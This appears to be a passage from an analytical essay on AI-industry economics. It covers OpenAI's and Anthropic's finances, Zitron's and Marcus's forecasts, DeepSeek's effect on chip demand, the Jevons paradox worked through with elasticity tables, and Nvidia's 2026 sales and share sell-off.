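OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Its operating loss more than doubled, from $8.8 billion to $20.9 billion (赵, *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, 2026, in Chinese). Losses kept growing in 2026, though more slowly than revenue. In the third quarter, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second; the third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion in shares paid to staff (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026, in Chinese).

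Anthropic has come much closer to breaking even. It made its first operating cash surplus, $3.9 billion, in the first half of 2026, on revenue that had risen from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion in a year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, the quarter would have been profitable.

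| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation around January 2025 | $150 billion | $60 billion |
| Latest valuation | $852 billion (early 2026, with new money) | about $1.75 trillion (19 November 2026) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, same quarter | −109% | +15% |

Anthropic's valuation comes from its first day on the stock market. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and its shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) put its market value at the close at roughly $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. At that share price,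 the totals imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares. The higher count may include shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and lenders but not yet issued.

The two companies sell similar products and face the same Chinese competitors, yet one loses more than it earns and the other roughly breaks even. A weak technical moat therefore doesn't by itself lead to heavy losses. Price competition has so far slowed Anthropic's growth without stopping it. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had taken about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Higher usage added about ten times as much. OpenAI looks weaker. Its annualised revenue was stuck at about $50 billion for the two months to the end of November, a fifth below its target, and it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out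 Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

### Zitron's and Marcus's predictions

After K3 came out, Marcus wrote that his warnings of January 2025 were "basically what has happened". His *China has all but caught up* lists several, including a near-tie between the United States and China, cheaper models, and continued losses at companies like OpenAI because they had no technical moat. He was largely right about the first two, and right that OpenAI kept losing money, but Anthropic had just finished a quarter with an operating profit, a figure it didn't publish until October. The list leaves out his January 2025 warning that the valuations of some AI companies might "drop precipitously". OpenAI's valuation has since risen more than fivefold, and Anthropic's more than twentyfold even on the lower estimate. Marcus also wrote in July that K3 might kill or greatly undermine the two companies'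 share listings, but Anthropic's broke the record four months later.

High valuations can't refute the claim that the companies are overpriced, since the sceptics dispute those very valuations. They do count against Zitron's forecast about fundraising, because he was predicting what investors would do. He allowed that OpenAI and Anthropic might get "another couple of billion dollars" from gullible billionaires, and OpenAI alone then raised $122 billion in one round. The API market has not collapsed either, and demand for new models increased OpenAI's API revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

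In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu, a programmer who has also scored the forecasts of well-known futurists, reviewed Zitron's wider record. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts they came from and dropped the predictions that were too vague to test. Luu judged nearly all the rest wrong. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. Zitron also said that Google's chief executive deserved to lose his job for forecasting 500 million users of Gemini, which later reached 750 million.

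Luu's review is openly contemptuous, relies on a chatbot's selection and, by Luu's own account, almost certainly contains errors. But Luu defends Zitron against the common charge that he wrongly predicted OpenAI would collapse within two years. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Zitron's poor record is a reason to distrust his confidence, but it doesn't refute the no-moat argument. Marcus had been making that argument since 2023, and OpenAI's losses are still consistent with it.

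In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron says of his critics in general that thorough work like his frustrates people who don't do any. His supporters more often say that he is early, not wrong. OpenAI's finances are consistent with that defence. But Zitron has written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and without dates it is hard to tell an early prediction from a wrong one.

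## Did DeepSeek show that spending on chips was excessive?

Zitron thought DeepSeek had exposed waste at the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In *Deep Impact*, he put their capital expenditure on generative AI at $200 billion and said they had spent it because they believed powerful models required ever more of Nvidia's newest GPUs. DeepSeek, he wrote, had built "near-identical models" for a fraction of the cost on older hardware. He quoted an estimate that the leading American labs each ran more than 500,000 GPUs, while DeepSeek had perhaps 50,000. He asked why anyone needed Blackwell, the generation of chips Nvidia was then introducing.

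The point about older hardware is weak. DeepSeek's H800s are from the same generation as the H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Zitron also wrote that a developer had run R1 on a 2021 laptop. The full model takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and that laptop had at most 64 gigabytes of memory. The developer was almost certainly running one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 under similar names.

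DeepSeek's efficiency is better evidence for Zitron, since V3 needed about an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1. But at $2 per GPU-hour, the same efficiency would have saved Meta about $56 million on Llama, less than a thousandth of what it planned to invest in 2025. Hyperscalers use most of their chips for other work, such as running experiments, answering users' requests and serving customers who rent them. DeepSeek's methods would make the $200 billion a waste only if they left those chips idle, which depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper.

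### Emanuel's case against Nvidia

Jeffrey Emanuel, whose essay circulated among investors the weekend before the sell-off, had a separate worry, that several threats to Nvidia's gross margin were arriving together. That margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was about 75%. Google and Amazon were designing their own AI chips, start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq were selling unconventional ones, and new software was making it easier to write programs for chips other than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's efficiency was another of the threats he listed.

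A chip that costs $25 to make and sells for $100 has a gross margin of 75%. If competition pushes the price down to $50, the gross profit on each chip falls from $75 to $25, and Nvidia has to sell three times as many to earn the same gross profit. Emanuel could therefore be right about Nvidia's shares even if demand for computing kept growing.

Nvidia has so far kept its margin, reporting 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, slightly more than in the quarter before the DeepSeek sell-off. It expects 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That would be a noticeable drop, but one quarter's forecast is little evidence of the lasting squeeze that Emanuel had in mind.

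### The Jevons paradox

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the alarm about chip demand with a post that began "Jevons paradox strikes again". He predicted that the use of AI would soar as it became more efficient and easier to access. Microsoft rents out computing, so he had an interest in people believing this.

The idea comes from *The Coal Question*, an 1865 book by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. James Watt's steam engine needed much less coal than earlier engines to do the same work. Britain still burned more coal, because steam power became worth using in many factories and mines where the old engines had cost too much to run.

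Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for each piece of AI work by a factor of g, and that the price falls in step, to 1/g of its old level. If the elasticity is e at every price, customers buy gᵉ times as much work. Each piece needs only 1/g as much computing, so total computing changes by a factor of

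gᵉ × 1/g = gᵉ⁻¹.

For a tenfold gain in efficiency, the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | AI work bought | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

So greater use alone does not produce the paradox. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers more than triple their use of AI, but chip sellers still lose two thirds of their business.

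How much sellers cut prices matters too. At an elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold improvement in efficiency more than triples the use of computing if sellers cut prices to a tenth, but raises it by only 12% if they cut prices to a fifth and keep the rest of the savings as profit. The price competition that Zitron and Marcus expected to ruin the AI labs would therefore be good for Nvidia, provided that the elasticity is above one.

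### Was cost holding customers back?

Zitron thought Nadella was wrong because cost had not been stopping anyone from building with AI. AI companies had received a third of all venture capital in the previous year, and any developer could try o1 and build a prototype without much money. But few had found a good use for reasoning models, and DeepSeek's were cheaper without doing anything new. In the table's terms, Zitron was assuming an elasticity close to zero, so the need for computing would fall almost as fast as efficiency improved.

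His argument works better for prototypes than for products. A prototype may use a few thousand tokens, but a company that uses an AI agent for every customer request pays for tokens each time. A task that took a million output tokens cost $60 with o1 and $2.19 with R1. If the task saved a company $20 of an employee's time, only R1 was worth using. Nobody would have noticed this potential demand in January 2025, because companies that found o1 too expensive for such tasks would have had no reason to start using it for them.

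*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by the economists Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, estimates the short-run elasticity at just above one and concludes that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the use of computing by only about a quarter. The estimate is too high to fit Zitron's argument, but it gives little support to Nadella's excitement. The long-run figure may well be higher, since developers need time to design products around a lower price.

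### Epoch AI's case for more spending

Epoch AI expected spending on computing to rise, but it thought Nadella had chosen a bad analogy. Most studies of modern energy use find that people respond to greater efficiency by using somewhat more, but not enough to cancel the saving. More efficient cars, for example, mostly lower the cost of driving. With water, greater efficiency has often increased total use. No economic law determines which will happen with AI, so Epoch AI looked for reasons specific to AI to expect higher spending.

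More efficient methods may increase spending on chips for two reasons. First, they make large training runs more rewarding. A lab that gets more from each GPU-hour can train last year's model for less, or spend the same money on a better model than it could have built before. Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's main techniques, including its memory compression, to keep working at much larger scales and so strengthen the case for bigger runs. Second, AI can replace things companies already pay for, above all labour. When AI gets cheaper relative to wages, companies may move enough of their budget to it that total spending on AI rises.

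Epoch AI supported this by pointing out that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, even as algorithmic progress kept reducing the computing needed for a given level of performance. This shows that greater efficiency doesn't always lower spending. It doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise, because investors could have paid for both the chips and the research as they grew more enthusiastic about AI.

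The essay also explains how its forecast could fail. If AI stalled at roughly the level of the chatbots of early 2025, nearly everyone who wanted one would eventually have one, and further efficiency gains would only make the same service cheaper to run. Something similar happened to computers in general. American spending on them grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, while the cost of computation collapsed. An analyst in 1999 would have had four decades of data in favour of continued growth, but spending shrank as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash.

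Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, sees some signs of saturation now. In a discussion that Krugman (2026) published in his newsletter as *bubbel trubbel*, Furman argues that as models improve, older ones become good enough for most purposes, just as most drivers don't need a racing car. But models have not stalled in the way Epoch AI's pessimistic case requires. They now carry out long software projects, which people were not buying from a chatbot in January 2025.

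### Spending since January 2025

Nvidia's customers did not cut back on chips. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the sell-off. The later figures come from Taboga and Nvidia.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | $39.3 billion |
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
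| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

Capital expenditure by the hyperscalers also kept rising. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $175 billion in 2024 and $295 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend around $500 billion that year. Meta's spending plan for 2025 came before the sell-off, although some accounts treat it as a response to DeepSeek. Its actual spending that year is better evidence, because it reached about $72 billion, well over the $65 billion at the top of the planned range. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products from Nvidia alone, according to secwatch.observer. AI cloud companies and other businesses bought another $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

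These figures refute the forecast that DeepSeek would reduce demand for chips. They also count against Zitron's expectation that hyperscalers would struggle to justify further purchases, at least to investors in 2025. Taboga calls the growth in Nvidia's revenue "Jevons paradox in practice", but revenue alone can't show that lower prices caused the growth, because AI was also getting better. Taboga also points out that reasoning models and agents need more tokens for each task, which would have raised demand for chips even if prices had stayed the same.

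A small change to the formula shows the difficulty. Suppose that better models make customers want B times as much AI work as before at any given price. Computing then changes by a factor of

B × gᵉ⁻¹.

Someone who sees only the total growth in computing use cannot tell whether efficiency raised or reduced it. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold. With an elasticity of 1.5 and no improvement in the models (B = 1), the use of computing rises 3.2 times. It rises by the same amount with an elasticity of 0.5 and a tenfold increase in what customers want (B = 10). Efficiency caused all of the growth in the first case, but in the second it held back growth that would otherwise have been tenfold.

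Growth in sales does not rule out overinvestment either. A company overinvests when it spends more than its future profits will justify, and its suppliers sell more while it does so. The railway and telecoms booms also produced years of rising orders. Zitron's prediction about demand has failed, but his claim that the spending will never pay for itself has to be tested against what the buyers earn from their chips.

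### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors began to doubt those earnings in October 2026. Kaul (2026) calculates in *Jensen Huang, the Pied Piper of AI, is back* that by 20 November Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5% from their record close of $239.2 on 6 October. Huang's return lifted them to $165.1 on 23 November, but they fell 5.9% the next day.

The scandal that led to Huang's resignation on 12 November explains only part of this decline. Euronews' *What could Nvidia be worth without Jensen Huang?* (2026) put the total loss by 13 November at nearly $2 trillion. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) attributed about $800 billion of that to the week of the revelations, so more than half of the loss had come earlier. The rebound is consistent with this, because it still left the shares 31% below their October high. In Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return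 lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026), the fund manager James St. Aubin warned that Huang's return did nothing to answer questions about the returns on AI infrastructure.

In *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson listed three causes besides the resignation: higher borrowing costs, signs of slower revenue growth at the AI labs, and fears that the November elections had strengthened politicians hostile to AI. He thought the causes could be making one another worse. Kaul describes one way this might happen. AI companies need outside money to buy computing, and falling share prices make that money harder to raise. A fall in Nvidia's shares could therefore reduce orders for its chips.

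Zitron (2026), in *The NVIDIA Bubble*, questioned where Nvidia's sales had come from. He drew on press reports that a company called Megaspeed had channelled restricted chips to Chinese buyers, and on an allegation by Culper Research that at least 20% of Nvidia's sales in its 2026 financial year, or more than $43 billion, had come through China. Culper is a short seller, which profits when a share price falls. If the allegation is true, demand for the chips was still real, but stricter enforcement could take away a large part of Nvidia's revenue. Zitron also wrote that Huang "is not coming back", but Nvidia announced six days later that he was.

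Thompson didn't think the shares looked like those of the dot-com bubble, when some companies traded at several hundred times their earnings. Nvidia was trading at less than 13 times its earnings. He also quoted Furman's calculation that the S&P 500 had risen about 135% since the end of 2019 while its companies' earnings had risen about 125%.

Nvidia's own price-to-earnings ratio changed even more. Just before the DeepSeek sell-off, its shares cost about 40 times annual earnings, estimated as four times the latest quarter's profit. On 20 November 2026, the same calculation gives less than 12. Earnings per share had tripled, yet the share price was lower than before the sell-off. The low ratio therefore partly reflects investors' doubts that Nvidia's profits will last, and it offers little reassurance if they are right.

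Peter Oppenheimer, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, had raised this possibility in the summer. He saw no bubble in valuations but thought "there may be an earnings bubble", according to *Wall Street's bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Accounting rules could allow one to form. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of GPUs, Nvidia records the whole sale at once and, at a 75% margin, a gross profit of $7.5 billion. The buyer spreads the cost over several years, say $2 billion a year for five years. In the first year the two companies' combined profits rise by $5.5 billion before tax and other costs, even if nobody has yet paid to use the chips. If the buyer then stops ordering, Nvidia's profit disappears and the buyer still has four years of costs to record. Furman's comparison of share prices with earnings cannot reveal this problem, because the spending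 raises both.

Rental prices are stronger evidence against overspending. Furman found that the price of renting an H100 had risen by more than 50% since the previous December, even though Nvidia launched the chip in 2022. If the hyperscalers had bought far more computing than anyone wanted, rents for old chips should have fallen. Thompson contrasts this with the early 2000s, when telecoms companies left more than 95% of their new fibre-optic cable unused. The $200 billion that Zitron called a waste paid for many chips of the H100's generation, and customers were competing to rent them by late 2026.

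High rents still depend on customers who can keep paying, and OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. The hyperscalers are stronger, but Krugman said their cash flow no longer covered their investment. In the same discussion, Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, worried about how much they were borrowing to make up the difference. He thought AI was "probably a bubble" because the spending, which he put at more than $1 trillion, was so far ahead of plausible earnings, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’* (2026). Meanwhile, Nvidia has been preparing for further growth. Its supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion by November, so a shortage in 2026 could become a surplus if its customers' lenders stop lending before those chips arrive.
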